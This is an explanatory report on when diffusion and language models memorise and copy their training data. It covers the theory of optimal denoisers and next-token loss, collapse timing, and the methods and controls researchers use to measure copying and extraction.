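# Memorisation in diffusion and language models: how dataset size and training time determine when models copy their training data

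## What does it mean for a generative model to memorise its training data?

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or video resembling the examples it learned from. ChatGPT, which writes text, and Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, both run on such models. Most of their output is new, but occasionally an output matches one of the examples word for word, or nearly pixel for pixel, which means the model has memorised that example. How often this happens depends mainly on how many examples the model trained on, how long it trained, how large it is and how often each example came up. Copyright holders and privacy researchers follow the question closely because the examples include newspaper articles, books and photographs of private people.

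### How the models train

Autoregressive language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model takes in the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate rule picks one token and adds it to the text, then the process repeats with the longer text. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) give the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably rank "time" highest after "once upon a".

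Diffusion models, the usual choice for images, work on the whole image at once. Pham (2026) describes the procedure in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*. Training adds increasing amounts of random noise to a clean image until only noise is left, and the model learns to reverse the process. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until the result resembles the training images.

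Diffusion and language models are both neural networks, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The number of parameters, p, ranges from a few million in a small research model for thumbnail images to 405 billion in the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 language model. Everything a model retains from training is in its parameters, and it keeps no separate copy of the examples.

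The training set consists of n examples. Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss on one token is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when P is 0.5, 0.11 when P is 0.9, and 0 when P is 1. For a diffusion model, the loss is typically the squared difference between the clean image and the model's reconstruction of it from a noisy version.

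In each gradient step, the computer works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, then makes all the changes together. Using every example for each step would be slow, so a step uses only a batch of B examples. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and τ is the number of steps taken so far.

How often a model trains on each example depends on the dataset size and batch size as well as the number of steps. If training draws on n examples evenly, then after τ steps with batch size B, the model has trained on each example τB/n times. Suppose the training set holds 1,000 photographs of cats and each batch holds 100. After 5,000 steps, the model has trained on each photograph 500 times. With 10,000 photographs, that number falls to 50. With the original 1,000 photographs and batches of 200, it rises to 1,000.

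A language model with a very large training set may go through it only about once. Most of the repetition then comes from duplicates in the data. For example, an article that appears on 300 websites is repeated 300 times in a single epoch.

### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

Memorisation means that a model's weights contain enough information about a particular training example to reproduce it exactly or almost exactly. Cooper and Grimmelmann use nearly the same definition and add that any method of reconstruction counts, including methods that bypass the ordinary prompt. Memorisation happens during training, and a copy the model generates later is evidence of it.

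Researchers need such evidence because nobody can read a photograph or a paragraph directly from a model's weights. In the best-known case, a team typed the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into Stable Diffusion and got back a photograph of her from the training set, slightly shifted and grainier than the original. So many different pictures would have suited that prompt that the match is very unlikely to be chance. Cooper and Grimmelmann contrast this with images of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, which a user made with OpenAI's DALL·E 3. The character is easy to recognise, and the images might raise copyright objections, but the training data contained no such scene, so the model had combined things it had learned separately.

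*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) loosely describes memorisation as unusually high probability on specific training sequences. In a language model, the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each of 50 successive tokens a probability of 0.3, its chance of producing the passage is about 1 in 10²⁶. At 0.9 per token the chance is about 1 in 200, and at 0.99 it is 60%. A passage with a 1 in 200 chance will seldom appear in ordinary use, but the weights still contain it, unless it was predictable anyway, like a run of consecutive numbers.

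How much the prompt contributes to copied output has become a legal dispute. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft and showed GPT-4 continuing its articles for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had probably manipulated the model or picked its examples from many attempts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick, measured finely enough and decoded, also contains any article. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a program that repeats its prompt can output any article without having memorised it, because the article is in the prompt, whereas GPT-4's continuations were not in its prompts. This seems right, provided that one subtracts whatever the prompt supplied before counting the rest as stored.

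The same essay separates two behaviours that the lawsuit treats as one. Extraction is when a user deliberately gets a copy out of a model. Regurgitation is when a model outputs a copy, whatever the user intended. Either one proves memorisation, but a model may have memorised a great deal without either happening, because the company that runs it filters its outputs or because nobody has tried the right prompt.

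### Why overfitting is a separate matter

Overfitting concerns averages over many examples. Researchers measure it by comparing the average loss on the training set with the average loss on a held-out set, which comes from the same source but is not used in training. Say the cat model has a loss of 0.10 on its training photographs and 0.12 on held-out ones. It reconstructs the training photographs better, and the gap is 20% of the training loss. Many authors call such a gap overfitting. Others use the word only once the held-out loss, after falling for a while, starts to rise. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), an early study of memorisation in language models, calls that later point "overtraining" to distinguish it from the gap.

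A model can overfit without producing any copies. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator that learns by competing against a second network, on 50 small photographs. They found that 83.6% of its outputs were closer to a training image than to any held-out image, compared with about 50% for a model that favours neither set. Yet none of 500 outputs came close enough to a training image to count as a copy. The same was true of all thirteen adversarial networks and variational autoencoders (another older design) they tested.

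Diffusion models show loss gaps too. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) found one in every diffusion model they tested, and it widened with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. They call this gap "structural memorization" and stress that it can exist whether or not any given output is a copy. This report uses the term "overfitting" for it.

Memorisation can also happen well before overfitting. *The Secret Sharer* reports that language models memorised rare, random training data long before the held-out loss reached its lowest point. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, found that larger language models memorised more of their training data before the held-out loss began to rise. This second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they counted a token as memorised whenever the model ranked it as the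 most likely next token, which includes predictable words such as "time" after "once upon a".

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tracked passages from which the fully trained language model Pythia-1B could reproduce 32 tokens. The loss on those passages had already diverged from the loss on comparison passages within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training.

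In some experiments, copying and overfitting do begin together. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained a diffusion model on text from Wikipedia and saw the held-out loss jump at about the time that exact or near-exact copies began to appear. For a model like that one, a rise in held-out loss is a useful sign of copying. The same test would not have revealed the early memorisation in Pythia, and it would have falsely indicated copying in the adversarial network, which copied nothing.

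### Novelty, fidelity and the contrast with classifiers

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, call the two goals of a generative model novelty and fidelity. Novelty means the outputs are not copies of training examples. Fidelity means the outputs have the quality and variety of the true distribution, the much larger population from which the training examples came. For the cat model, that population is all the cat photographs someone could have taken.

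Novelty and fidelity are each easy to achieve alone. A program that outputs random coloured dots has perfect novelty but no fidelity. A program that picks one of the 1,000 stored photographs at random always outputs a convincing cat, but it has no novelty, and even its fidelity is limited because it can never show a cat outside those photographs. Marion and Wu reserve the word "generalisation" for models that achieve both novelty and fidelity.

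Fidelity scores do not show whether a generative model is copying its training data. In experiments, two standard scores were nearly the same whether computed against training or test images, even as the model shifted to producing copies.

Generative models are expected to produce something new, unlike classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, for example by labelling a photograph "cat" or "dog". In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It labelled every training image correctly and got 85.75% of the test images right. They then gave the training images random labels and trained the same network again. It fitted all the random labels, which it could do only by storing them one by one, and its test accuracy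 fell to 9.78%, no better than guessing.

So the network had enough capacity to memorise every label. When trained on the true labels, it fitted them all and still did well on new photographs, which theorists call benign overfitting. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, consider this paradox resolved by analyses of simpler models, in which the training procedure itself favours solutions that work on new data.

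A classifier can fit its training set perfectly and still label new images correctly, because the correct label for a new cat is the same word it learned for the old ones. But a generative model that fits its training photographs perfectly copies them instead of producing new ones. Maillard and Goldt therefore describe a perfect fit as "no longer benign, but detrimental" to making new samples.

Language models and diffusion models are both trained to fit their training data perfectly, and neither loss rewards novelty. A language model lowers its loss by raising the probability of the exact words in its training text. Kaiser and Kollmann note that a diffusion model with the lowest possible training loss can produce only training examples.

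In ordinary use, by contrast, large models very rarely produced long copies. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave everyday writing tasks to chatbots of that year and searched for the answers in ten terabytes of web text. Between 7% and 15% of the output, depending on the model, belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that already existed online, though many strings of that length are stock phrases. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. These figures are lower bounds, since the web collection ended in March 2022 and the models had probably trained on text it did not include.

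The same thing happens on a scale close to the cat example. Majhi and Bagchi trained a small diffusion model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100,000 steps, in batches of 128, so each image appeared 12,800 times. Copying would have lowered the loss further, yet only 2 of 500 outputs were copies. After 300,000 steps, there were 24. When they trained on 100 images for 100,000 steps, each image appeared 128,000 times and 483 of the 500 outputs were copies. These results raise the question of why a model whose training rewards copying rarely copies in one case and almost always copies in another.

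## Why would a perfectly trained model produce only copies?

Neither the diffusion loss nor the language-model loss rewards novelty. A diffusion model that could represent any function and was trained to the lowest possible loss would generate only training examples, and an exact formula describes how. A language model trained under the same conditions would also write only its training texts, although its loss does not determine how it would continue an opening that is not in the training set.

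### The best possible denoiser

An image is a list of d numbers. For a CIFAR-10 photograph d is 3,072, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the training images. At noise level σ, training adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) random noise with standard deviation σ to each number, and the network that tries to remove it is the denoiser D. Writing z for Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the squared-difference loss is

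L(D) = average of ‖D(xᵢ + σz) − xᵢ‖² over all images i and all noise z,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all d numbers.

*Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) derives the denoiser that minimises this loss. Noisy versions of xᵢ form a Gaussian cloud centred on xᵢ, so the noisy images together form a mixture of n clouds, one per training image. Where clouds overlap, a noisy image x could have come from several training images. Nothing in the loss ties the answer at one x to the answer at another, so one can minimise it at each x separately. There it is a weighted sum of squared distances from D(x) to the training images, and the point that makes such a sum smallest is the weighted average:

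D\*(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) xᵢ, with wᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/2σ²).

The weight wᵢ(x) is the probability that x is a noisy version of xᵢ. The weights add up to 1. The images nearest to x get most of the total, and their share grows as σ falls. An image that occurs twice in the training set contributes two terms, so it counts double.

The same calculation gives the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. For the mixture of clouds, the score is (D\*(x) − x)/σ², which points from the noisy image towards the weighted average. It is called the empirical score because it depends only on the training images. Replacing the n examples with the whole true distribution would give the population score. Developers want the population score, but they can compute the loss only on the training images they have.

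Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, proved that the empirical score minimises the loss however one weights the noise levels. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, point out that no other score does, so a diffusion model must learn this one to reach the lowest possible loss.

### Two images of one pixel each

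Take the smallest training set that shows the effect: two images of a single pixel, one black (−1) and one white (+1). The weighted average then simplifies to

D\*(x) = tanh(x/σ²),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. Suppose the noisy pixel is a light grey, x = 0.3.

| Noise level σ | Weight on white | Denoiser output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
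| 1 | 0.65 | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 2.13 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.75 |

With heavy noise, the grey pixel could have come from either image, so the best guess is near the middle. At σ = 0.3 it almost certainly came from the white one, and the score points strongly toward white. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) works through an equivalent two-point case and finds the noise level at which the noisy distribution's single peak splits in two. For examples at −1 and +1, that level is σ = 1.

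In the deterministic version of generation, lowering the noise from σ to a smaller σ′ moves the pixel from x to D\*(x) + (σ′/σ)(x − D\*(x)). At x = 0.3 and σ = 0.3, the denoiser outputs 1.00, which is white. Halving the noise moves the pixel to 0.65, and two more halvings move it to about 0.83 and then about 0.91. Each halving halves the remaining distance to white, so the pixel is exactly white when the noise reaches zero.

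If the true distribution contained every shade between −1 and +1 equally, the population score would keep the pixel grey, because the best denoiser at x = 0.3 and σ = 0.3 would return about 0.29. A light grey pixel would be a good new image, but the empirical score turns it into one of the two training images.

The one exception is a pixel that starts at exactly 0, which stays there because it is equally far from black and white. Baptista and colleagues give the same example with two points in a plane, where every start on the line midway between them ends at the midpoint. For any finite set of distinct examples, they proved that a generated sample can settle only on a training example or on a boundary where two or more examples are equally near. They conjecture, but have not proved, that a random start has zero probability of ending on a boundary. Their simulations agree, so copying is certain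 for practical purposes.

### When a sample commits to one example

A real training set has thousands of images, and it may take some time for a half-denoised sample to settle on one. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) uses methods from statistical physics to calculate when this happens, assuming that generation follows the exact empirical score. The sample starts as little more than random noise, then settles into a broad class, such as pandas rather than seashores. Up to this point the empirical and population scores nearly agree, so the sample could still become a new panda. Later it collapses, which means that one training image dominates the score and the rest of generation only sharpens that image.

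The timing follows from comparing volumes. Noisy versions of one training image fill a ball around it, with a radius proportional to σ. At low noise the n balls are separate islands. At high noise they overlap and cover the same region as noisy versions of all possible images, so the training set leaves no trace. Collapse begins where the total volume of the balls equals the volume of that region. In d dimensions volume grows as the d-th power of width. If the data are Gaussian with standard deviation s in every direction, noise widens them to √(s² + σ²), and the two volumes are equal when nσᵈ = (s² + σ²)^(d/2). Solving for σ gives

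σ_C = s / √(n^(2/d) − 1),

which is the formula of Biroli and colleagues converted from their time variable to a noise level.

For 1,000 images with d = 3,072, the formula puts collapse at a noise level of about 15s. The noise on each pixel is then fifteen times the variation between images, so each of the 3,072 values carries little information, but together they are enough to identify one example. With 50,000 images, collapse still happens at about 12s. Lowering it to s would take 2¹⁵³⁶ images, a number with 463 digits, because the dataset needed to avoid collapse grows exponentially with the dimension. Even then, a sample that follows the empirical score all the way to zero noise lands on a training example. The larger dataset only delays collapse until so little noise is left that one could stop beforehand and keep a clean, new image.

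Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to match, so photographs do not vary independently in all 3,072 directions. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (George, Veiga and Macris, 2025) extends the calculation to data confined to a lower-dimensional part of the space, where the timing depends on the ratio of the two dimensions. For the simplest case, Gaussian data on a flat k-dimensional subspace, the volume comparison gives the same formula with k in place of d. When k = 30, bringing σ_C down to s takes only 33,000 examples, but bringing it down to a tenth of s still takes about 10³⁰.

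Dodson and colleagues bounded the transition for 1,000 real photographs from CIFAR-10. In their setup, generation starts at a noise level of σ = 80 and ends at 0.002. They added noise to a training image and bounded the weight that the exact denoiser puts on that image. On average over 20 images, the bounds guarantee with 95% probability that this weight is below 0.6 when σ is above 22.5, and above 0.95 when σ is below 2.25.

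Biroli and colleagues also tested their theory on trained networks, using 200 pictures from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, and 2,000 pictures of pandas and seashores from ImageNet. They paused generation partway, made two clones of the unfinished image, and completed each with different random noise. If both clones reliably ended on the same training picture, collapse had already happened. The measured collapse times closely matched the predicted ones. The team had to keep the training sets small because with more pictures the network could not reproduce the sharp empirical score at low noise.

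That difficulty may help explain why deployed models copy so little. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that copying disappears in practice long before the dataset becomes exponentially large. The models must therefore stop short of the minimum of their loss, either because they are too small to represent the empirical score or because training ends before they learn it.

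### The same result for language models

Suppose a language model trains on three sentences:

- The cat sat down
- The cat ran away
- The dog ran home

Each sentence requires four predictions, twelve in all. Some predictions share an opening, so there are only seven distinct openings, counting the empty one before the first word, as *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) does. After "The", the next word is "cat" twice and "dog" once. If the model gives "cat" probability q and "dog" probability 1 − q, its average loss there is −(2/3) log q − (1/3) log(1 − q). This loss is 0.69 at q = 1/2 and 0.84 at q = 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.64, when q = 2/3, the frequency with which "cat" follows "The" in the training data. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves that predicting the observed frequencies minimises the loss for any opening that occurs in the training data.

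The other openings work the same way. After "The cat", the best prediction is "sat" or "ran" with probability 1/2 each. After "The cat sat", it is "down" with probability 1. The first sentence therefore has probability 1 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/3. The other two also have probability 1/3 each, so any other sentence has probability 0. Sampling from the trained model is equivalent to drawing one of the three training sentences at random, which is the empirical distribution. If one sentence appeared twice in the training set, its probability would rise to 1/2.

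The result depends on the model using the whole opening. A model that used only the previous word would give "away" and "home" equal chances after "ran", whichever animal was running. One time in six, it would write "The cat ran home", which is new and sensible. A model that uses the full opening gives that sentence probability zero. In a large collection of text, an opening of a few dozen words usually occurs in only one document, so the best prediction is the rest of that document, word for word.

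Real language models can approach this minimum but not reach it. Thrampoulidis (2024) explains in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* that the last step of the network turns its outputs into probabilities that are always above zero. Ruling out a word completely would take infinitely large parameters. The lowest possible loss for the three sentences is log 3, or about 1.10 per sentence, because even a perfect model cannot predict which one will come.

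### What each loss leaves undetermined

"The bird" never occurs in the three training sentences, so what a model writes after it doesn't affect the loss. Many different models therefore share the lowest loss, and the training procedure determines which one results. Thrampoulidis worked out which one it is for a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. A perfect model never generates "The bird" on its own, since each word it writes continues some training text, but a user can type it as a prompt.

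A diffusion model with Gaussian noise has no such gaps. Gaussian noise can in principle turn any image into any other, so every possible input has some probability of arising from the training set, and the formula for D\* gives an output for it. Given a noisy photograph of a dog, a perfect denoiser trained on cats would return a cat or a blend of cats.

Whether the loss determines the best output for every input depends on the kind of noise. As *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* describes, the most popular diffusion method for text hides random words instead of adding Gaussian noise, and the model fills them in. If the visible words match no training text, that input never occurs in training, so the loss does not determine how to complete it. Another method replaces words with random ones, which can produce any input, so the loss determines the best output for every input.

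In practice, training with Gaussian noise leaves gaps too. At low noise, an input far from every training image is too improbable to come up in any realistic amount of training. Dodson and colleagues compared the exact denoiser for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a network trained on the same images. The network mostly generated copies, with 92.2% of 256 generated images less than a third as far from one training image as from any other. They then gave both denoisers noisy versions of test images. Below σ = 0.3, the exact denoiser returned something close to a single training image almost every time. The network did so most often between σ = 1.1 and 5.3, but even there at most 26% of the time, and almost never at the lowest noise levels.

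So a network can copy most of the time even when it differs widely from the empirical score. To find out which noise levels mattered, the team swapped in a second network that was trained on 50,000 images and never copied. Using it only between σ = 0.14 and 8.4 cut the copying rate from 92.2% to zero. The reverse swap over the same range raised the second network's rate from zero to 92.2%. Swaps at only higher or only lower noise levels changed the rate by about one percentage point at most.

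## How can one tell a copy from a new output?

In that experiment, an output counted as a copy if it was less than a third as far from one training image as from any other. A stricter rule would have lowered the 92.2% copying rate. Researchers use many such rules for images, text and sound, and two rules can give different results for the same model. Some rules compare outputs only with the training set, while others also require a held-out set to show how close an output can come to the training data without memorisation.

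### Comparing images with the training set

The one-third rule counts an output as a copy if its distance to the closest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second closest. Distance here means the ordinary straight-line distance between two images' lists of pixel values. If a generated cat is at distance 4 from the closest training photograph and 15 from the next, the ratio is 0.27 and the cat counts as a copy. If the distances are 6 and 15, the ratio is 0.4 and the cat counts as new. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* applies this test to 32,768 generated images at a time and notes that the threshold fits human judgements of similarity.

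The ratio of an output's distances to its closest and second-closest training images is a better test for copying than a fixed distance limit. For example, a generated picture of a white cat in snow has so little detail that it lies near many pale training photographs. A fixed limit might flag it as a copy, but the ratio will not, because the two closest photographs are about equally near.

The rule can fail when the training set contains duplicates. Suppose the set holds the photograph at distance 4 twice, with the second version saved at slightly lower quality and at distance 4.2. The ratio is now 0.95, so the rule classifies the same copied cat image as new. If the two photographs are identical, an exact copy gives zero divided by zero. This matters because duplicated images count for more in the training loss and are the most likely to be copied. Removing duplicates before the comparison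 solves the problem, provided that one also finds the near-duplicates.

Another weakness of pixel distance is that when a model shifts or crops a photograph, many pixel values change even though the picture is recognisably the same. Marion and Wu therefore used SSCD, a neural network built to detect copied images. It turns each image into a list of features, which should be similar for edited versions of the same picture. The usual measure of similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, while (1, 0) and (1, 2) have a similarity of 0.45. An output counts as a copy if its similarity to any training image exceeds 0.6. Duplicates don't affect this test, because only the closest match matters. But the test drops the adjustment for crowded subjects, so two different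 faces in the same pose may score higher than two different landscapes.

Both tests measure copying across the whole image, so they usually miss a memorised logo in an otherwise new photograph. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures copying in separate regions of each image and finds more memorisation than whole-image tests had revealed.

Tests that prompt an image model with a training caption can also miss a memorised picture. According to *MAGIC*, a paper on auditing diffusion models, these tests depend on the exact pairing of caption and image, so routine changes to prompts can make them fail. Instead of using a caption, *MAGIC* proposes searching for a short numerical input from which the model reconstructs the picture. This search needs controls, because the input itself can carry some information about the picture.

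According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), the simpler method of comparing mel-spectrograms (charts of a sound's energy at each pitch over time) seems to detect copied audio more reliably than searching in a learned feature space. Few developers of music models publish any such measurements.

### Giving a language model the opening

With text, researchers usually give the model the beginning of a training document and check what it writes next. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a text as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains it directly after some opening of k tokens and the model produces it exactly when given that opening. The model always picks the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number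 is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

The opening and the continuation are typically 50 tokens each. According to *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), 50 tokens is the shortest continuation that researchers tend to accept as evidence. In the training data of GPT-Neo, an open family of language models, 50 tokens is about 127 characters.

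A longer opening makes extraction easier. Carlini and colleagues found that the largest GPT-Neo model, with 6 billion parameters, could complete 33% of their test sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. The team over-sampled repeated text, so these percentages don't describe the whole training set. But a model can fail to complete a text from 50 tokens even when that text is stored in its weights.

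The test can also give different results when repeated. Eichin and colleagues drew sequences from an existing catalogue of texts that Pythia models could reproduce for 32 tokens when given the preceding 32. When they ran the same test, they could not confirm about 10 to 20% of the sequences. They sampled only 64 per model, but the problem appeared across model sizes. They think the likely cause is small numerical differences between their hardware and software and those used to make the catalogue.

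Tiny differences in probability can matter because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. If the correct token has a probability of 0.401 and a rival has 0.400, a rounding difference can reverse their order. The model then writes the rival, and everything after it may change. If one token in 200 flips, about 15% of 32-token sequences fail the test. Eichin and colleagues question whether such a strict test gives a robust definition of memorisation, and their doubt seems justified for any sequence that contains a near-tie.

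### Using the probability instead

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replace the yes-or-no answer with the probability that the model generates the training text. A near-tie between two possible tokens hardly affects this probability. It can be calculated without generating any text, because one run of the model over the opening and the true continuation gives the probability of each token in the continuation, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole continuation.

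Let q be the probability of producing the continuation in one attempt. The chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. To reach a 95% chance, m must be at least

log(0.05) / log(1 − q).

In one example, Pythia-12B reproduced the training text for 36 tokens under greedy decoding. The correct next token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding produced a different one, and the output never returned to the text. The greedy test counts this text as not extractable. Yet with random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens correctly. A user would need about 6 attempts on average, or 17 for a 95% chance of getting the full text at least once.

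The probabilistic test needs a threshold, commonly 0.001. This is stricter than it may look, because over 50 tokens it requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

For diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens in any order, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) multiplies together the probabilities the model gives each correct token at the step where it fills that token in. For text, *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* instead lets the model write freely, compares each output with the closest training text position by position, and averages the results. An average cannot distinguish a few exact copies from many loose resemblances, and one extra letter at the start of a copy misaligns every later position.

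### Copies with small changes

An exact-match test also misses copies that differ from the training text by only a comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts a continuation as nearly exact if at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions turn it into the training text.

One example is the passage in *The Great Gatsby* that begins "They were careless people". Given the opening, the language model Llama 1 13B has a 14.3% chance of continuing exactly as the book does. Its most probable continuation, at 14.8%, has an ellipsis where the book has a full stop. A third version, two edits away, has a probability of 6.7%. Together the three come to 36%, and a wider search for variants raises the total to at least 72%.

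The search is the hard part because there are far too many variants to check. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, changing at most two tokens in a 50-token passage already gives more than a trillion variants. The team's method keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations, extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens, and keeps the best 20 of the resulting 800. It repeats this until the last token, where it keeps all 800 and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the training text. The total is a lower bound, since the search may have dropped some variants. The method takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples, whereas a reliable estimate from random sampling can take 100,000 samples.

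They then tested OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, on 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from that data. The share that counted as extractable depended on the test:

| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most inclusive test finds about four times as many extractable sequences as the strictest one in the same model and text. All four tests found rates near zero for Wikipedia text written after the training data ended, so guessing alone does not explain the extra matches.

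For *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, 1,606 sequences reached the 0.001 threshold only when variants were counted. In 1,289 of these, the exact text could not appear under the sampling rule, often because of a difference as small as the spacing around a dash, which few readers would think makes a passage new.

### How many matches would occur by chance?

A model can also match its training data without having memorised it. If a language had only 1,000 valid sentences and 600 of them were in the training set, a model that had learned the grammar perfectly and picked valid sentences at random would match a training sentence 60% of the time.

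Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, correct for this. They treat the outputs as a mixture: with probability λ the model copies a training example, and otherwise it samples fairly from all valid outputs. The observed rate of matches is then λ + (1 − λ) × fair rate, which rearranges to

λ = (observed rate − fair rate) / (1 − fair rate).

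If 700 of 1,000 outputs match training sentences in the tiny language, λ = (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25. We would expect this 70% overlap if a quarter of the outputs were copied and the rest sampled fairly. At 60% overlap, λ would be zero. The same overlap is stronger evidence of copying when there are more outputs. A fair sampler would produce at least 70 matches in 100 outputs about one time in forty, but would practically never produce at least 700 in 1,000.

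Their own models learned strings from an artificial grammar with 6.44 billion valid strings, of which 20,000 were in the training set. A fair sampler would match a whole training string about three times in a million outputs, so the correction hardly matters for whole strings. It does matter for the shorter pieces that make up each string, because the training set can contain a large share of all the valid pieces. With the correction, the team could detect models that copied pieces before they copied whole strings.

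λ measures any excess of training material, whatever the cause. A model that simply overuses common patterns would also get a positive λ. The formula also requires a count of all valid outputs, which an artificial grammar provides. Nobody can count the valid photographs of cats or the valid paragraphs of English.

### Matched controls for real text

For real text, one can estimate how often a model would pass the test without memorisation by running the same test on a model trained on different data. Carlini and colleagues gave the same openings to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of web text. It completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. This baseline is only approximate, because GPT-2 might be worse at predicting text in general, which would make it too low, or might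 have trained on some of the same pages, which would make it too high.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from its Wikipedia training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. Given 50 tokens of context, the model exactly reproduced the next 10 tokens of 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, calculated from the newer passages, was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions would be expected from ordinary prediction. Putting the two rates into the formula for λ gives 5.8%.

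With 50-token continuations, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. The false-positive rate came from a single match, which turned out to contain text from the training data. The 50-token convention therefore looks well chosen, and studies that count much shorter matches without controls probably overstate memorisation.

The same approach gives a threshold for probabilities. Suppose there are 999 control passages and the acceptable false-positive rate is 1%. A passage counts as memorised only if its probability exceeds that of the tenth most probable control. An unseen passage would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it would land in the top ten 1% of the time. The argument fails if the controls differ from the training passages in some other way, for example if newer Wikipedia entries are harder to predict.

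Controls can also reveal when a prompt makes a model output text it has not memorised. One published test for memorisation searches for any prompt that is shorter than the target text and makes the model output it. Cooper and colleagues used this test to find a prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But they also found one that made it produce a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. The test therefore cannot show that the model memorised the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

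The team then measured how much of individual books Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. They paired each book in the training data with a later one by the same author and used the probability of the later book's most probable passage as the threshold for memorisation. They first had to remove quotations of older works from the later books. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had very likely trained on.

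By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. But the probability thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, and even a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to appear. The team therefore calls a passage extractable only if it would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that counts falls to 12.3% for exact copies and 18.7% for nearly exact ones.

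The larger percentages are evidence that training on a book left traces of it in the weights. Calling all of that text memorised is generous, because a probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens averages only 0.38 per token. Each threshold also rests on a single control book and has no guaranteed false-positive rate.

### The loss gap and the first copies

Checking thousands of outputs is slow, so many researchers instead track the gap between training loss and held-out loss. Marion and Wu treat copying as starting at the training step where the two losses begin to separate. This method needs little extra computation and no similarity threshold.

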